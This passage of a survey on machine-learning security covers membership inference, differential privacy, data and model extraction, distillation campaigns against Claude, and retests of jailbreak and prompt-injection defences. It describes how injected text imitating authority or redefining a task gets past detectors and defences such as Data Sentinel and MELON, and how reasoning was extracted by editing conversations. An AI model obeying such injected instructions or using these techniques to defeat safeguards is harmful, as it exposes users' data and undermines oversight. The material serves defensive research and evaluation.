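*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), also from November, gives one reason the condition-number method is weak. A large condition number doesn't prevent fast learning if the loss is steep where the attacker starts. The paper's method, BECON, is designed to put the released model on a plateau, where the gradients for harmful training are small. BECON made harmful fine-tuning harder in the paper's own tests, but it wasn't among the four methods that Li and colleagues attacked.

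## 2016 to 2026: Extracting training data and copying models

Some attackers try to extract information from a model rather than change its behaviour, and they often need only the ability to send queries. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. Training-data extraction recovers the record itself, and model extraction copies the model's weights or abilities. A developer can provably limit what a model reveals about any one training record, though this usually makes the model less accurate. Nobody has a comparable proof that a useful model can't be copied.

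### Membership inference with shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everybody else. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, to help doctors choose drug doses. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has the disease. The model might also reveal that people with some visible trait tend to have a genetic condition, but that applies to everyone with the trait, whether or not their records were used in training.

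Models often behave differently on records they learned from, typically by giving the right answer with more confidence. The attacker doesn't know the target's training data, so the attack uses imitations of the target, called shadow models, whose training data the attacker chose:

1. Collect records like those the target learned from, or invent records and keep the ones that the target classifies confidently.
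2. Train several shadow models on different parts of this collection, if possible with the same commercial service that trained the target.
3. Query each shadow model about records that were in its training data and records that weren't, and save the probabilities it returns.
4. Train an attack model to tell from those probabilities whether a record was "in" or "out".
5. Query the target about the record of interest and pass its answer to the attack model.

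Shokri and colleagues tried this on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It still reached 90% against Google's models when it used only invented records. Accuracy was above 70% on a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records.

### Why average accuracy misleads

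*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes a few people, while the second is practically useless.

Real attacks have the same problem. The simplest one classifies a record as part of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It did much better on images with very high loss, which it correctly identified as absent from the training data, but most attackers have little use for that information.

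Researchers now usually report the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attack identifies, at a fixed and very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Suppose 1,000 people out of a million are in a training set:

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members named | Others named | Share of named people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
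| 60% | 40% | 600 | 399,600 | 0.15% |
| 8.4% | 0.1% | 84 | 999 | 8% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 10 | 69% |

The attack in the top row finds the most members, but the attacker can't tell which of the 400,200 named people are members. Carlini and colleagues achieved the rates in the lower two rows on CIFAR-10 with a new attack.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Some records are easier to learn than others. A model may be confident about a typical photograph of a horse that wasn't in its training data, and less confident about a strange photograph that was. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) therefore compares the target's answer on a record with the answers of other models on the same record:

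1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them learn from the record and half don't.
2. Get each shadow model's probability *p* for the record's correct label, and convert it to a score *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities don't.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the "in" models and another to the scores of the "out" models.
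4. Calculate the target's score on the record, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

5. Call the record a member if Λ is above a threshold, which the attacker sets high enough to keep false positives rare.

Suppose that, for an unusual photograph, the "in" models average 6 and the "out" models 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target scores 5, Λ is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy photograph, the averages might be 6.2 and 6.0. A target score of 6.5 then gives a Λ of only 1.08, which is almost no evidence. An attack that looked only at the loss would wrongly judge the easy photograph more likely to be a member, because the target is more confident about it.

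Carlini and colleagues tested older attacks under the same conditions as LiRA. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as in Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Separate loss threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
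| Confident guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Among the older attacks, the least accurate were the best at reliably identifying members. Good performance on new data was also a poor guide to privacy. The CIFAR-10 models had 90% test accuracy and the ImageNet models 65%, but the CIFAR-10 models leaked more at low false-positive rates.

LiRA's main drawback is the computation needed to train its shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets, and each took about six minutes to train for CIFAR-10, but nobody could train 256 copies of a leading language model to run the attack. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) tries to reduce the computation by comparing the record with many others and counting how often it looks more like a member than they do. LiRA is still the standard when training shadow models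 is practical, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes it as the state of the art.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

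$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Epsilon (*ε*) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. Delta (*δ*) allows a small chance of exceeding that limit, and must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a program that published one random record in full could meet the definition.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose *D* contains the record and *D′* doesn't, and let *S* be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

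$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a *δ* of 0.00001 and an *ε* of 1, the attacker can identify a member at most 0.27% of the time, hardly better than the 0.1% achieved by guessing. With *ε* at 4, the limit is about 5.5%. With *ε* at 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit. Applying the definition to the answer "not a member" lowers this to 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful.

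Like a certificate against evasion, this guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's method. It also holds for every record, however unusual, even if the attacker knows all the other records.

Developers usually train neural networks with this guarantee using DP-SGD. At each step, the developer calculates a separate gradient for each example in the batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a set length, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise before updating the weights. Shrinking the gradients limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides most of that movement. *ε* depends on the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

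The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, especially from rare examples. By 2024, nobody had combined a moderate guarantee, such as an *ε* of 8, with high accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least without extra public data. Part of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Feldman proved in 2020 that when data contains many rare cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to reach the best possible accuracy.

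An audit measures leakage from the other direction. The auditor attacks the trained model and rearranges the inequality to get the smallest *ε* that could explain the result:

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

For example, an attack that identifies 30% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate shows that *ε* is at least 5.7, apart from sampling error. If the developer claimed an *ε* of 1, either the proof or the program must be wrong. An audit that finds little leakage doesn't confirm the guarantee, since a better attack might find more.

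### Five privacy defences retested

Because provable privacy reduces accuracy so much, researchers have proposed many defences without proofs. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five of them. Their main criticism was that a true-positive rate calculated over a whole dataset is still an average. They illustrated this with a "defence" that uses its training data only to reveal whether one particular person's record is in it. That person has no privacy, but the defence passes the standard test if the dataset is large enough.

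To see how uneven leakage is, researchers used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models and calculated LiRA's success rate separately for each image. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 4% of members overall but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

Aerni and colleagues made 500 "canaries", records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, because training thousands of models for every defence would have been impractical. They trained 64 models per defence, included each canary in the training data for half of them, and measured the attack's success on the canaries alone. The table compares these results with a standard LiRA test on ordinary images. Both columns give true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

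| Defence | How it works | Standard test | Adapted test on canaries | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for lower confidence, then returns random confidence values in the original order | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.3% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| SELENA | Teaches the final model about each image using only models that didn't train on it | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93.1% |
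| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns features without labels, then adds a simple classifier | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | As above, with a different way of learning features | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
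| DP-SGD, least noise | | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.9% |
| None | | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% |

Of the five defences, data-free distillation leaked the second most, after RelaxLoss, although it had looked the most private. Some researchers had argued that it protected privacy because the synthetic images didn't look like the real ones.

The attacks and canaries had to suit each defence. HAMP scrambles its confidence values but keeps the predicted label, so Aerni and colleagues used only the labels it gave to 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image. This nearly tripled the attack's success on ordinary images, and most of the remaining increase came from mislabelled canaries. Self-supervised learning mostly ignores labels, so mislabelled images weren't especially exposed, but unusual images were, particularly when the attacker had direct access to the part of the network that learns features.

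SELENA came with a proof that its group of models reveals nothing about an image to someone who queries only that image. However, a mislabelled image also affects what those models learn about similar images, and the wrong label can reach the final model that way. SELENA's inventors had thought a dataset was unlikely to contain a mislabelled image with a near-duplicate, but Aerni and colleagues found such pairs in CIFAR-10.

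Most of the canaries were artificial, but on undefended models they leaked about as much as the most vulnerable real image. A low average leakage also does little to reassure someone whose record is unusual. A more serious limitation is that all the tests used CIFAR-10.

DP-SGD did far better than the other defences at similar accuracy, although its noise was too weak for a meaningful guarantee. For the version with 88.3% accuracy, the proven upper bound on *ε* was more than 3,000, while the attack's 2.7% success rate implied a lower bound of only 3.3. None of the original evaluations of the five defences included a version of DP-SGD with more than 80% accuracy, which made them look better than they were.

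### What language models reveal

Membership inference is harder against large language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these models learn from more data and go over it fewer times, so each document leaves a weaker trace. Many attacks designed for these models also skip the shadow models to save money. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), most attacks that don't adjust for each text's difficulty can't distinguish an easy text the model never trained on from a hard one it did train on.

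In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran the full LiRA attack on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using shadow models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. Because AUC is an average, a low value doesn't show that every document is safe. Some researchers now combine the weak signals from many documents, which might show a publisher whether a developer used its archive but reveals little about any one page.

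Extraction gives more direct evidence because the attacker obtains the training text itself. Testers usually count an extraction as successful if the model produces a long passage that matches the training data exactly or almost exactly. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Training the model to behave as an assistant had hidden the memorised text from ordinary prompts but had not removed it.

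*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce whole books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a passage from a book when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's trained refusals. The attempts didn't always succeed. A failed attempt may mean that the model never memorised the book, or only that it refused to recite it. (Attackers can also use injected instructions to steal files that an assistant has access to, but those files needn't have been in the training data.)

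Differential privacy can rule out much of this. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its guarantee has an *ε* of 2 and a tiny *δ* for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which limits a membership attack to about 0.74% true positives at 0.1% false positives. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training documents, but said the model was about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee also weakens for information that appears in many sequences. If ten sequences contain the same phone number, their combined *ε* is 20, at which the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection.

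### Solving for a model's weights

A copy can succeed by having the same weights as the original, giving the same answers on most inputs (called fidelity), or doing the same job about as well. A thief who wants to sell a rival service needs only the last. Someone planning an evasion attack wants high fidelity, so that attacks developed on the copy also work on the original.

For simple models, an attacker can calculate the weights exactly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability *p*:

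$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

Each query gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough. Suppose a model with two features returns 0.50 for the input (0, 0), 0.73 for (1, 0) and 0.12 for (0, 1). The left-hand side is then 0, 1 and −2, so *b* is 0 and the weights are 1 and −2. The attacks worked on models hosted by Amazon and BigML. If a service returns only labels, the attacker has to search for points where the label changes, much as Lowd and Meek had done with spam filters. This still works but takes many more queries.

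Large language models have far too many weights for this, but part of one can leak in a similar way. The last layer of a language model turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so every list of scores is a combination of a few thousand basic patterns. An attacker who collects enough lists can count the patterns, which reveals the width of the network, and can recover the last layer up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this attack on two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The rest of each network remained secret, so the attackers couldn't run a copy.

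### Copying abilities through answers

A competitor can copy a model without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

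Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, this campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses. NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make similar accusations against six companies, including these four, in a joint September advisory on distillation.

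The copiers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer. Anthropic replaced this with summaries, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on Anthropic's defences, gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs for models to fix. A student model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks, and one trained on summaries still solved 71.8%.

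Anthropic also added classifiers that block attempts to extract the full reasoning. It restricted new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and began charging for some blocked requests. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these measures had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

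That is a large reduction, but the figure measures how much text the copiers got, not how good their models are. It also includes only the extraction Anthropic detects. Even if the figure is right, 1% to 10% of a campaign as large as Alibaba's would be 1.5 to 15 million exchanges, and the upper end is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February.

The laboratories copying models also adapted. One tested over 12,000 techniques for extracting reasoning, one per request, and built a larger attack from the few that worked. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its stronger safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

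Rate limits have little effect on an attacker with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged fewer than 860 requests per account per day, a number that a busy programmer's coding agent might also send. Detection is difficult because some of the traffic comes from real users. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, but they report that copiers check the quality of answers to detect this.

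A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers, which another model trained on them may pick up. It can help the owner show that copying took place, but it doesn't prevent copying, and a copier can weaken it by rewriting the answers before training. Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either, because it protects individual training records rather than the model's general abilities.

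These measures make copying slower or more expensive, which may be enough if the copy is out of date by the time it is finished. But some copiers don't need to query the model. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' sessions.

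## 2022 to 2026: Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the retesting of language-model defences

An attacker can try to make a language model break its rules just by sending it text. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro showed that asking a model to ignore its earlier instructions could work, as Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) recount in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*. Researchers responded with defences that seemed to stop nearly every attack, but most tested them only on lists of old attacks or against weak automated attacks.

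### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get a forbidden answer. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an innocent user may lose data or money as a result. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who hid requests for favourable reviews in their own papers, in case a language model reviewed them. Some publications call jailbreaks "direct prompt injection", so a success rate for "prompt injection" may refer to either attack.

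The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaks affects which defences can work and how to test them. With prompt injection, a developer can at least mark which text came from outside. In a jailbreak the whole message comes from the attacker, so there is nothing to separate. A program can check whether an injected instruction made an assistant send an email, but somebody has to judge whether a jailbroken model's answer is harmful.

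### Why text is harder to search than images

Someone attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient by changing every pixel slightly, but someone attacking a language model has to replace whole tokens, because there is no token halfway between "send" and "delete". The gradient can help the attacker guess which replacement might work, but a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> possible texts of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues point out that one well-known gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a single text of that length.

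However, a text attacker can usually write anything, with no limit on how far the input may differ from an original. People are good at using this freedom. Expert humans routinely did better than algorithms at attacking language models, whereas simple algorithms broke image defences far more effectively than any person could.

### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second*. All four repeat the same basic loop of proposing a text, scoring the target's response, keeping the most promising attempts and using them to make new ones.

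A gradient-based attacker uses the target model's weights to choose which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues found such attacks unreliable and used one against only one defence. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained with a reward that rises as its text comes closer to working. A search attacker uses a language model without training it. The model rewrites earlier attempts, another model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the search keeps a varied pool of the best. Human attackers read the responses and devise new attacks.

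Most language-model defences had never faced a strong attacker of any of these kinds. Their inventors typically tested them on a fixed set of prompts, often ones that had worked on older models. Common choices are HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates an office in which an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's, and the benchmark supplies ready-made attack templates.

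A fixed set of prompts can still expose a weak defence if the prompts are varied enough. Jaiswal and colleagues collected prompts from online forums, code repositories and research papers, and tried them on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Long prompts with elaborate chains of reasoning consistently got past all five of the lightweight defences the team tested.

### Twelve defences retested

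For each of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The table gives their main results. For the four detectors, the figures are for Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro.

| Family | Defence | Idea | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Mark which text to trust and tell the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
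| Prompting | RPO | Use an algorithm to find a safety prompt that blocks known attacks | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Train the model against examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Train the model to keep instructions and data apart | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Train the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
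| Detection | Protect AI Detector | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Detection | PromptGuard | As above | 94% |
| Detection | PIGuard | As above, designed to raise fewer false alarms | 71% |
| Detection | Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Check whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Run the agent again with a different request and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

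AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but that lowest rate was for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 28% of the time, barely below the 30% with no defence. Both methods draw the model's attention to the user's task, which doesn't help if the injected text presents the attacker's task as a necessary part of it. RPO's safety prompt had a similar weakness to the trained models, because its inventors had optimised it against attacks they already had.

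Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo in its inventors' tests and 96% of the time in the retest. The three training defences learned from examples made in advance or by weak attacks. Many successful attacks imitated messages with more authority than the user's. Image defences trained on precomputed examples had failed in much the same way. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a 2026 OpenAI system that is closer to adversarial training because it trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

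Three of the four detectors were small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The injections that got past them often read like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to block those injections would also block much legitimate text. The search attacker also had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which many real attackers would not have.

The Data Sentinel paper had reported almost no missed attacks. The retest found text that left the secret key undisturbed but redefined the job, so the target did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request that the attacker isn't supposed to know. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the instruction as coming from the data. Even when the attacker didn't know about the second run, the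 search found text that triggered the action only in the real one. Full knowledge of the method made this easier.

Results also varied widely between models. This table covers the defences tested on AgentDojo that work with any model. The middle columns are for Gemini-2.5 Pro and the last two for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
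|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a fixed test on that model would have given even a useless defence a perfect score. PIGuard was the hardest to beat on Gemini, but it also stopped the assistant from completing nearly half the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do. Spotlighting seemed to help GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, though they didn't run one.

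### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AgentDojo scenario, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Nobody told them which defence, if any, was in place, but they beat every challenge.

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, sometimes with only about 50 queries, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. But this compares one run of an algorithm with the best result from hundreds of people. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two.

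The twelve defences shouldn't be ranked by their percentages, because the benchmarks, goals and attackers differed. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous resources, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A criminal can't watch a stranger's assistant respond to 800 emails, but may be able to practise on their own account with the same product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these designs in most of the scenarios.

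### Later retests

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built MetaSecAlign and released it openly so that researchers could develop attacks and defences together, and others have kept attacking it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several defences on the small model Qwen3-4B, using the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack on each. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had been among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues achieved much higher success rates, perhaps because their attackers were stronger.

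*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended systems with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's job was unusually easy to define because the developer knew exactly which secrets to block, whereas no comparable check exists for "harmful advice".

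Some evidence also suggests that newer models are harder to attack. *AgentDyn* (2026) tried standard templates and its own hand-made adaptive attacks on three recent models. The adaptive attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, only slightly more often than the best template. The paper concludes that attacks are lagging behind defences. But the search attack had succeeded in 75% of AgentDojo scenarios on an undefended GPT-5 Mini. Although the scenarios were different, a gap that large suggests that the hand-made attacks missed many weaknesses a long search would have found.

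An average over many scenarios can hide a serious weakness. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set three leading models against one another in 945 contests. The attackers won 108 (11.4%), but the results varied greatly by scenario. In a larger follow-up with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, another copy of Opus 4.6 failed to protect a secret in 38 of 60 contests, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the attacker invented an authority, it never succeeded against Opus and succeeded once against GPT-5.4, but it succeeded 47 times against Gemini.

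A newer version of a model isn't always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks much better than Opus 4.8, but that Fable 5.1 lost most of the improvement. A company that upgraded to Fable 5.1 relying on its tests of Fable 5 would have overestimated the new version's resistance to jailbreaks.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

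A low success rate per attempt may give little protection. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will succeed 63% of the time. In the human contest, 0.4% of submissions against one version of Gemini succeeded with MELON in place, compared with 11.1% without it. That is a large reduction, but about one submission in 250 still succeeded.

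Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much retrying helps an attacker. They tested two open models on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the fixed test, each request got one attempt with a prewritten prompt. In the adaptive test, another small language model wrote up to ten prompts for each request, revising the prompt after each failure.

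| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B, up to ten | Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | Llama-3.1-8B, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder of safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attack success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. On Llama, the safety reminder and Spotlighting did not differ meaningfully in the fixed test, but Spotlighting turned out to be about twice as easy to beat.

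Most of the rise on Qwen came from the extra attempts rather than from anything the attacker learned. In a smaller test with 100 requests, an attacker that never saw Qwen's replies succeeded on 70 against the undefended model, and one that saw them succeeded on 72. Against the layered defence, they succeeded on 41 and 48 respectively. Hiding the reasons for a refusal would therefore have helped only a little.

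If the attempts had been independent and every request equally difficult, the formula would have predicted 98% success against undefended Qwen and 64% against the layered defence. The real figures were lower because some requests are much harder than others. If, for example, half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, a hundred attempts will succeed on about 43% of requests, not the 63% that the formula predicts from the 1% average. A tester therefore has to run all hundred attempts, because their combined success rate can't be calculated from the average rate for a single attempt.

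The layered defence combines Spotlighting and the safety reminder with a check in which the model rereads its own answer before releasing it. The check accounted for most of the improvement over Spotlighting. However, the full combination raised the share of harmless requests refused from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. These requests were deliberately worded to sound harmful, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. Bayoumi and colleagues warn that their attack, ten attempts by a small model, was modest and that a more determined attacker would do better.

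### Who decides whether an attack worked

Jailbreak tests can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a program or another language model judge them. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, showed how much the results depend on which judge is used. They sent the same 250 prompts to each of seven open models and judged the answers in two ways. A simple rule counted an attack as successful unless the answer was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. A language model, Phi-4-14B, labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

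| Model | Success by the simple rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models by the simple rule, the second least vulnerable if partly harmful answers count, and the least vulnerable if they don't. The rankings differ partly because the rule's list of refusals contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 "successes" against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals of this kind, and removing them cuts its attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%.

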